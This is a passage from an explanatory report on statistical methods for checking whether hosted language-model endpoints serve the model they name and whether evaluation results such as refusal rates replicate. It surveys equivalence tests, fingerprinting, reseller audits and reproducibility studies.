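If a two-sample test finds no significant difference, the system may be unchanged, or the tester may have collected too little data. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) warns that researchers often mistake such a result for evidence that an effect is absent. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero. But testers can show that any difference is too small to matter if they first decide how large a difference would matter.

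This is called equivalence testing. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the two systems on some measure, such as the refusal rate, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference that the tester is willing to tolerate. The null hypothesis is now that the systems differ by at least that much:

$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\ge\delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<\delta.$$

The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new rate is lower by $\delta$ or more and the other to rule out that it is higher by $\delta$ or more. The tester declares the systems equivalent only if both tests succeed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.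 With too little data the interval is wide and the test fails, so a tester can't establish equivalence by collecting a small sample.

Suppose an endpoint refused 90% of 200 harmful requests in March and 90% of 200 freshly chosen ones in May, and the tester had decided to tolerate a difference of 3 percentage points. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −4.9 to +4.9 points:

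$$\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.9\times0.1}{200}}\approx\pm4.9\%.$$

The tester can't claim equivalence. With 1,000 requests each time, the interval would be about ±2.2 points and the claim would succeed. With fewer than about 540, it would fail even if the two observed rates matched exactly. (Using the same requests both times usually narrows the interval.)

The same test can distinguish between real systems. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares systems that turn written rules into workflows, using 635 rules and a preset margin of 5 percentage points. One system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best system built on GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass. However, each system produced only one answer per rule, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between repeated runs.

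Variation between training runs can decide the outcome of an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two training methods whose average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had differed by less than 0.006. This was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test could not establish equivalence with only two training runs per method. They calculated that a two-run design had only about a 3% chance of doing so, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. Adding test questions can't remove the variation between runs. Similarly, sending more questions in one afternoon can't remove a hosted model's day-to-day variation, so an evaluator should spread an equivalence test over several days.

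The right margin depends partly on the purpose of the test. Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring an endpoint's noise in a pilot study and setting the margin from that, so that testers don't require more consistency than the endpoint ever had, as their own 99% rule did. But a margin based on noise does not account for harm. An endpoint whose refusal rate normally swings by 8 points would get a wide margin, even if an 8-point drop would be dangerous. For a safety claim, the margin should be based on the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. If the endpoint is too noisy for that margin, the evaluator needs more data or has to leave the question open.

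The tester also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any pair of systems will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have met, and presents these figures as bounds on the possible effect, not as findings of equivalence. For one replication with 33 items, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations. The paper treats that result as inconclusive because the true effect could still be fairly large.

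## Can outside queries show that a host serves the model it names?

To check whether a host serves the model it names, a tester needs a trusted reference, which is a copy or endpoint of that model that the tester has reason to believe is genuine. For an open-weight model, the tester can download and run the published weights. For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own endpoint. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and the reference and compares the answers with a two-sample test. A monitor uses the same kind of test to compare an endpoint's answers in March and May.

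*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a host can depart from the reference, such as serving a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. The host may do this to save money or because the machines that run the requested model are busy.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization. A host's system prompt can also change the name a model gives. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style are better at telling different models apart, and reached about 98% accuracy in earlier work. But when Cai and colleagues trained them to tell four open models from their quantized copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, no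 better than chance.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the distributions of answers directly. Their main test uses 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asks for a continuation of up to 50 tokens. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from each side. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

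$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference and $h$ and $h'$ are two from the host,

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,h)].$$

The MMD is zero if the host and the reference have the same distribution, because answers from different sides are then as similar, on average, as answers from the same side. Suppose the reference answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the host gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two host answers match 50% of the time, and one answer from each side also match 50% of the time. The MMD is $0.68+0.50-2\times0.50=0.18$. A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

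The statistic compares answers position by position, so it can't detect a change that alters how tokens combine but leaves the token frequencies at every position the same. This limitation matters little for common changes. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, and it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It rarely distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic at this sample size.

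Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same statistic on smaller models. It detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that copy. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power (the probability that it detects a real difference) on the model in question before treating a pass as reassuring.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They used the published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision as references and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that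 would change the distribution of answers.

A large distance doesn't prove that the host is running another model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but Perplexity's answers looked like less varied versions of Llama's, which a different sampling setting could explain. Distance was only a moderate guide to performance. On a coding benchmark, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between pairs of endpoints, so a customer who cares about coding still has to test it directly.

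### Ranking each answer against the reference

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt from the host. The tester must have the model's weights and generate many answers to each prompt locally.

The tester scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. At each position, the model's most likely token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero and one with many unlikely tokens scores high. The tester then finds the percentile of the host's answer among the local ones. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts.

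The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ percentiles, one for each prompt. With four prompts, percentiles of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because all four of the host's answers are more unusual than most of the reference's.

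The prompts can come from real conversations, so the test's requests look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues found that it detected quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models more often than the MMD test did when both used the same number of requests and a 5% false alarm rate. They also tried it on five models at three commercial APIs, where its results closely matched those of other tests.

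### One-word fingerprints

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints models by their answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full set has ten such requests in four languages. Collecting the answers of 165 models through OpenRouter cost $34.44.

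The tester compares the host's answers with those of a trusted endpoint, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The tester accepts the host if the average distance is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine hosts but accepts fewer impostors. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3% with the full set and 9.5% with 240 one-word requests. Those 240 requests cost between a fraction of a cent and a few cents.

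An auditor should expect more errors than that. Bruckner calculated these rates by splitting each model's answers into two halves from the same mix of hosts, but an auditor compares different hosts. In that harder comparison, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Even an error rate of 7.3% produces many false accusations if substitution is rare. If one host in twenty substitutes another model, about 60% of the hosts that fail the test will be genuine:

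$$\frac{0.95\times0.073}{0.95\times0.073+0.05\times0.927}\approx 60\%.$$

Among 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model, Bruckner found ten whose distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner describes these pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which is too strong. The typical distance between different models was 0.463, and GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service were only 0.392 apart. Llama 3.2 3B at two other hosts does fit the description, with a distance of 0.716, well above the typical figure.

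Fingerprints can also suggest which model is answering, though less reliably. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's fingerprint was as close to an open Qwen model's as fingerprints from two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. That would fit a model built on Qwen's weights. But one of NVIDIA's models, a documented descendant of Llama, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, because heavy further training can erase the original pattern. The method also doesn't cover models whose hidden reasoning the user can't switch off.

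Token counts give another clue to a model's family. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, compares how many input tokens two endpoints report for the same texts. If the endpoints use the same tokenizer, the difference should stay constant, because it comes only from fixed hidden instructions. An anonymous model called Ox Alpha reported 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3 on text after text, and its developer later revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Three unrelated models seemed to match on short prompts, but the differences varied once Xi added long texts. This method can't distinguish versions that share a tokenizer, and it relies on counts that the host reports. Xi's method lets an auditor conclude "cannot attribute" when the evidence is too weak, which is better than naming the closest match from a list.

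### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host may send only some of its requests to another model. Let $P$ be the named model's distribution of answers, $A$ the other model's, and $r$ the share of requests diverted at random. The host's distribution is then

$$Q_r=(1-r)P+rA,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_r-P=r(A-P).$$

Every difference in probability is multiplied by $r$. Suppose the named model begins an answer with "The" 20% of the time and the other model does so 60% of the time. Replacing the named model completely raises the frequency by 40 percentage points, but diverting a tenth of the requests to the other model raises it by only 4 points, from 20% to 24%.

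Random variation in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, $n$. To keep the difference equally visible above the noise, the tester must keep $r\sqrt{n}$ constant, so $n$ has to grow roughly as $1/r^2$. A test that needs 200 answers to detect a complete replacement needs about 800 if the host diverts half the requests and about 20,000 if it diverts a tenth. (The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by $r^2$, but its random variation between identical distributions shrinks as $1/n$, which gives the same rule.)

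A tester can do better by looking for individual answers that the named model would hardly ever give. If the host diverts 10% of requests to another model, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 answers comes from that model. If the tester could always recognise such an answer, the number of requests needed would grow only as $1/r$. Real answers are rarely that distinctive, especially when both models come from the same family.

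The number of requests needed also depends on how different the two models are, which the tester may not know in advance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, a method that estimates how much each query reveals before it sets the number to send. It also estimates the share of diverted requests and identifies a likely substitute. When the model was completely replaced, IRIS had an AUC of about 0.99 with its smallest sample, similar to an existing fingerprint classifier. An adapted version of the rank test levelled off near 0.74.

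### Allowing for honest differences

The tests so far assume that the host and the reference use the same or nearly the same settings. Hosts often choose their own default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. All of these change the distribution of answers, so a test against a single reference may flag a host that is running the right weights. The difference is real, but the flag is a false alarm if the tester wanted to know whether another model was answering.

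Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by testing against a whole range of honest settings. The host passes if any of them could plausibly have produced its answers. The method needs the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Collect one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts. Run the named model locally to find the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability.
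2. Score each answer by how much more surprising it is than the model's own answers would be on average. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, all at temperature $T$, the score is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

3. Choose the temperature at which the scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the answers together.
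4. Count the answers that still score above 3. Flag the host if there are more of them than the threshold allows.

The tester sets the threshold by running the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and using the most lenient limit that any of them requires. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics chip.

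Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and it flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short check of whether the temperature setting worked, so nobody has confirmed what these endpoints ran. The result depends heavily on which settings the tester counts as honest. When the researchers excluded penalties for repeated words from those settings, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

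The power tests mixed real answers from other models with locally generated answers from the named model. With 10% of the answers substituted and 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash every time. The previous Qwen release was much harder to detect in short answers, at 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. The threshold with 200 requests was seven odd answers, and only about 20 answers came from the older model, so more than a third of those usually had to look odd. When the older model's long answers came from its developer's platform, the detection rate was never above 7%, even with 25% substituted and 400 requests.

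Adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparisons when their thresholds were set to tolerate the same honest settings. Mei and colleagues designed the comparison and adapted the rival tests, and the MMD test had only two answers per prompt instead of ten. The MMD test still failed on Qwen in a separate check with ten answers per prompt.

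| Test | Reference needed | Requests in a typical audit | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Weights or a trusted endpoint | 200–250, under $1 | 5% false alarms; detected a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked models |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | One per prompt | 5% false alarms if settings match; power varies with the change |
| One-word fingerprint (Bruckner) | Trusted endpoint | 240, at most a few cents | 9.5% of each kind, from split samples |
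| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Weights | 200, under $0.16 plus local computing | At most 6.9% false alarms on 26 endpoints; usually detected at least 69% of 10% substitutions |

API-TAIL tolerates some changes that can matter to someone who wants to reuse an evaluation. It is designed to pass a host that penalises repeated words, even if the penalty lowers a coding score. When answers were short, it also passed hosts that had quantized the weights to 4 bits. But one host documented adding its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A pass is therefore evidence that another model isn't answering many of the requests, but the host may still be using a different configuration from the one the evaluator tested.

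### Resellers behind published research

Some researchers reach closed models through unofficial resellers, often because the developer doesn't sell access in their country or charges more. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Of 92 API-based language model projects from two major 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one reseller. These papers give the official model name, but the reseller may have used a different model.

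Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth between September and December 2025, with eight models at each. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the model in its database with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually different from that model's. In a controlled trial, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of tests on endpoints that served the advertised model, a rate that would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24. Error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches, though the trial included only three such endpoints and the resellers may use settings that the trial didn't cover.

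Of the 11 mismatches, four pointed to a different developer's model, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o mini. Three pointed to another DeepSeek version or mode, and in two of these the non-thinking model seemed to answer requests for the thinking one. The remaining four pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so these four cases may be routing mistakes or errors by the tool.

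An auditor can also name the wrong substitute even when something has clearly changed. At two resellers, answers from the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, which a model that small could hardly have achieved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the named model on standard tests, but it seems likelier that the model actually served was missing from the database and GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry.

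Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Its fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or sharply limited the model's reasoning to save money. The resellers may well have served the right weights, but a paper that reported 37% as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would still mislead readers.

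Safety results also differed between official services and resellers. On one test of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a study that used a reseller would have understated the official model's risk. On another test, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through one reseller. These results cover only three services. Four of the 17 have since closed, so nobody can now check what those four served.

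### Ten commercial gateways

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many developers' models through one account. Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. It records features of each answer, such as its correctness and the number and length of its reasoning steps. Classifiers trained on answers from the developers' own endpoints then test whether each answer resembles the named model's.

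The classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Nine gateways offered the model, and the share ranged from 13% to 97% across them, with 275 answers from each. All ten gateways offered GPT-4o, and the share for that model ranged from 47% to 95%.

These percentages can give a rough estimate of how many requests went elsewhere. If the classifier recognises a share $t$ of genuine answers and a share $f$ of the substitute's, and it recognises a share $s$ of the gateway's answers as genuine, then

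$$s=(1-r)\,t+r\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{t-s}{t-f}.$$

One gateway had $s=34.9\%$ for GPT-5. With $t=97.1\%$ and $f=0$, about 64% of its requests would have gone to another model. This estimate assumes that everything else was the same. If the gateway had added a system prompt or limited the model's reasoning, genuine answers might also have looked unfamiliar, and the share of requests sent to another model could have been much lower.

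In a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o usually failed to recall facts through one gateway that it recalled through OpenAI, possibly because the gateway dropped earlier parts of the conversation. Another gateway charged 62.8% more than its published prices implied, though eight of the ten charged exactly the expected amount. Lin and colleagues measured from one location over a limited period and didn't name the gateways, so a customer can't use the results to choose a service.

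### Two routes to one Gemini model

In June 2026, an independent researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter at the same time, with the same visible settings. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The model almost always refused the most dangerous requests through either route, and nearly all the differences were on less severe ones.

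The researcher repeated the run three days later and again found a large gap in the same direction. To check whether the method produced the gap, the researcher sent the requests twice through OpenRouter, and the disagreements split evenly, nine each way. OpenRouter lists two Google services for this model. When the researcher chose each in turn, compliance by a cruder measure was 27% on one and 2% on the other, yet both returned the same dated version string.

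Several things limit what this comparison can show. The researcher couldn't see what OpenRouter sent on to Google, so a hidden instruction or a different setting could explain the gap even if the weights were identical. The labels for the two Google services came from OpenRouter. In the main comparison, each request got only one answer per run, and 36 of the 100 decisions on OpenRouter changed between the first two runs. Compliance through OpenRouter then fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days under the same version string, so the size of the gap depended on the date. It also depended on the context given with the requests, since changing one detail of that context lowered compliance on one of the two services from 24% to 4%.

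One person ran this study on one model and one gateway with 100 requests, so it can't establish how often such gaps occur. But it shows that a refusal rate measured on one route may not apply to another, even when both report the same version.

### Probes that resemble ordinary use

As with monitoring over time, a provider can treat test queries differently if it recognises them, so testers keep their prompts private, change them often and make them resemble everyday use. The rank test and API-TAIL can both use prompts from real conversations, and Bruckner proposes rewording simple questions for each audit.

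This makes selective treatment harder but doesn't rule it out. Bruckner has not yet tested whether a fingerprint stays the same when the questions are reworded, and a tester who changes the questions may need new reference answers. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, prove for image classifiers that a probe more sensitive to tampering than ordinary inputs is also easier to distinguish from them. If something similar holds for language models, testers who use the least conspicuous probes will need the most queries.

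### When the vendor is the only reference

Nobody outside the company can run a closed model's weights. This rules out the rank test and API-TAIL, which need the model's own probabilities. The tester can still use the MMD test or a fingerprint to compare a reseller with the vendor's endpoint, but has to trust that the vendor is serving the right model with the right settings.

The vendor's endpoint can be the faulty one. The August 2025 bug affected Anthropic's own servers but not Amazon's service, so a tester who used Anthropic's endpoint as the reference could have flagged Amazon's service for being different. If a reseller's outputs differ from the vendor's, the test alone can't show which of the two differs from the model that an evaluator tested.

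A tester also can't audit the vendor this way, because there is nothing independent to compare the vendor's endpoint with. Agreement between a reseller and a vendor in May shows only that their answers were similar then. To connect either one to an evaluation from March, a tester needs answers saved in March or some proof from the provider of what it ran.

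## What does a failed replication show?

Suppose that in March a research group sends 100 harmful requests to a hosted model, M, and reports 90 refusals. In May another group sends M 100 requests and gets 78 refusals. (The example is invented.) There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- Error: the March group made a mistake, such as counting failed requests as refusals.
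- Chance: both groups counted correctly, but one or both got an unusual sample of answers.
- Method: the groups used different wording, settings or rules for what counts as a refusal.
- System: the provider changed the configuration behind the name, or served the two groups differently.

### Ninety refusals, then seventy-eight

Chance is the only one of the four that the two counts can test by themselves. Together the groups got 168 refusals from 200 requests, or 84%. If the true rate was the same both times, the gap in standard errors is

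$$z=\frac{0.90-0.78}{\sqrt{0.84\times0.16\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx2.3.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation. The size of the drop is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22 percentage points.

If both groups sent the same 100 requests, they should count the answers that switched. The net change must be 12, but $z$ could range from 2.1 (22 answers switched from refusal and 10 switched to it) to 3.5 (12 switched from refusal and none switched to it).

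These calculations allow only for chance variation in individual answers. If M's refusal rate also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of, say, 4 points, the first $z$ falls to about 1.6 and chance becomes a reasonable explanation again. This is one reason to repeat a test several times on each side. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that social scientists compare distributions of results instead of looking for exact matches. Human coders vary too, and would probably label some of the same texts differently a year later.

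Even if chance is ruled out, the counts can't divide the remaining probability between method and system. Let $D$ stand for the two counts. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{system}\mid D)}{P(\text{method}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{system})}{P(D\mid\text{method})}\times\frac{P(\text{system})}{P(\text{method})}.$$

A looser filter could lower the count from 90 to 78 about as easily as a stricter definition of "refusal" could. The first ratio on the right is then about 1, so the counts barely change the odds. A larger sample wouldn't help a reader tell whether the method or the system was responsible, even though 900 and 780 refusals out of 1,000 would raise $z$ to 7.3.

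### Evidence that separates the explanations

| Explanations to tell apart | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Error or chance | A recount of the March transcripts, which exposes a counting mistake but confirms an unusual sample |
| Error or method | The March code and transcripts, which show whether the March group followed its own stated procedure |
| Error or system | A recount of the March transcripts; if it still gives 90, the March system did refuse 90 requests |
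| Chance or method | Several runs of both methods on M over the same days |
| Chance or system | Several runs on each occasion, or baseline probes from March |
| Method or system | The March code run on M in May, baseline probes, or an open-weight control model |

The most direct way to tell whether the method or the system caused the gap is for the May group to run the March group's code, unchanged, on M. If the code gives about 90 refusals, the May group's method probably explains the gap. If it gives about 78, the method is not the reason, and either the March group made an error or M has changed.

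Even if M no longer exists, the May group can check the scoring in a similar way by applying its own grading rule to the answers in the original March transcripts. If it counts 79 refusals, the difference in grading explains nearly all of the gap, and there is no need to suppose that M changed. If it counts 90, the groups grade alike, and the remaining possible causes are the wording, the settings and the system. Complete transcripts also contain the exact requests, so the May group can check the wording and settings too.

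Baseline probes test the system more directly. Suppose the March group stored answers to a set of probes, and repeating the probes in May would reveal a difference 80% of the time if M had changed enough to affect refusals and 5% of the time if it hadn't changed at all. Finding a difference would multiply the odds of "system" over "method" by $0.80/0.05=16$. Finding none would multiply them by $0.20/0.95\approx0.21$, which favors "method" by nearly 5 to 1.

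Real probes are less decisive, because M may have changed in a way unrelated to refusals. If such changes trigger the probes in another 30% of cases, a positive result multiplies the odds by only $0.80/0.35\approx2.3$. A negative result from harmless one-word probes is no evidence that a misuse filter stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend stored fingerprints of behaviour for research as a lightweight sign that a replication has reached a changed system, and the fingerprints can support little more than that.

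An open-weight control is a downloaded model that both groups test alongside M. Its weights can't change between March and May, so any drop in its refusal rate beyond chance variation has to come from the method or from the software and hardware that run it. Suppose the control refused 70 of 100 requests in March. If it refuses 58 in May, the method probably explains M's drop as well. If it refuses 69, a change in M is the leading explanation.

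A small control sample can leave the result inconclusive. In the second case, M's rate fell by 11 points more than the control's, but with 100 control requests each time, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points and $z$ is 1.3. With 1,000 control requests each time, $z$ would be 2.0. A control also can't detect a change of wording that affects M alone, such as one that sets off M's filter. Still, the May group can run both groups' code on a control even if the March group never used one, and even after the provider has retired M.

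*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) provides an example of such a check. The researchers had used a language model, Qwen, to label texts about topics such as protest and assassination, but not with the version of the inference software they had specified in advance. They repeated the labeling with the specified version and with JSON mode, a setting for structured output. This changed 1.05% of 20,754 labels and moved the study's main measure by at most 0.5 percentage points for any concept, so they could show that their deviation hardly mattered. With a hosted model, they could not have ruled out a change of model between the two runs.

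### When the replication succeeds

If the May group had also got 90 refusals, M could still have changed. The provider might have loosened a filter while training the model to refuse more often, or M might now refuse different requests. The test could also have missed a real drop. If the true refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 85%, two samples of 100 would show a statistically significant gap only about one time in five.

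*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports a successful replication. Its researchers had GPT-4 classify texts for 14 tasks and repeated the work six months later, in November 2023. Accuracy rose by 0.007, and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 0.022. The researchers reasonably concluded that performance on these tasks had not changed significantly. But OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4 in June, between the two rounds, so the similar scores may well have come from different models.

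### Five studies, rerun

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat published studies that used commercial models. Of 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers could get the code to work for only five of the 18. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and checked whether the published values fell within the middle 95% of their own results.

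| Subject of the study | Model version in the original | Model in the rerun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | GPT-4, no version given | gpt-4-0613 | Published success rates far above every rerun |
| Summarising code | gpt-3.5-turbo, no version given | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | No published value in range |
| Writing regular expressions | June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 5 of 26 values in range |
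| Finding security flaws | GPT-3.5, no version given | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | About two-thirds of values in range |
| Parsing software logs | Version fixed | Not specified in the account of the rerun | 25 of 32 values in range |

Angermeir and colleagues counted the last two studies as partly reproduced and the other three as not reproduced. Full reproduction is a demanding standard, because even with the same method and system, a published value would fall outside a 95% range one time in twenty. If the log study's 32 values were independent, the chance of all of them falling inside would be only $0.95^{32}\approx19\%$. Some ranges were also too wide to be a useful test. In the study of security flaws, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied from 50% to 82% between runs of one set-up, so almost any published figure would have fallen inside the range.

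The code translation study is a real example of the problem with M's refusals. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but none of the 15 reruns got above 56%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The researchers who did the reruns had to guess the version of GPT-4 and rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, so the gap could come from the model, the rebuilt software or a mistake in the original. For the regular expressions, they knew they were using a later model, but they also had to reconstruct the missing evaluation code.

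The log study gave a fixed model version, and its replication came closest to the published values, as one would expect if versions matter. But one study can't establish that, and Angermeir and colleagues found no feature clearly associated with better replication results. Their table also lists a fixed version for the code summary study, while they write in the text that it gave none. They had hoped to test OpenAI's promise that dated models stay stable, but too few studies named a dated model.

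Angermeir and colleagues reviewed 85 papers, 69 of which used OpenAI models, and reran five. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) inaccurately cites this work as showing that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced.

### Missing code, missing settings, missing models

Most of the failures happened before anyone could check whether a model had changed, and a stable model name would not have prevented them. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 left out too much to recover. Among the 18 that looked complete, six lacked files, six had problems with unspecified versions of other software, and five had faults in their code. A study could have more than one of these problems.

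Missing settings cause a different kind of failure, in which the code may run but nobody can interpret the results. Only 29 of the 85 papers reported the temperature, and eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Ten of the 18 packages that looked complete didn't specify the model's dated version.

Retired models affected five of the 18 studies. Angermeir and colleagues call this the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. They reran two of those five studies but had to leave out the parts that used retired models.

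*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), an audit presented at the ACL conference, found similar gaps in the records of more complex systems. It examined 55 papers on systems that retrieve documents, use tools or chain several prompts together. It found no randomness controls (seeds, sampling strategies or repeated runs) in 75% of the papers and no logs of the intermediate steps in 61%. The instructions for judging answers were missing from 37%, and 27% didn't describe the judge's configuration. A replicator can't estimate how much of a gap between results is due to chance without repeated runs, and can't recount the original result, as in the refusal example, without logs or judging instructions.

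Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct 20 of the evaluations on paper, using only the article and its appendix, and succeeded with two. Even those two are puzzling, because success required a full specification of the model and, by their own table, none of the 20 papers gave one. They ignored linked code, which might have filled some gaps. Since they reran nothing, their figures measure how often information was missing, not how often results would have failed to replicate.

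### How far chance alone can move an agent's score

Omitting the number of runs matters most for agents, because a small early difference can change everything the agent does afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

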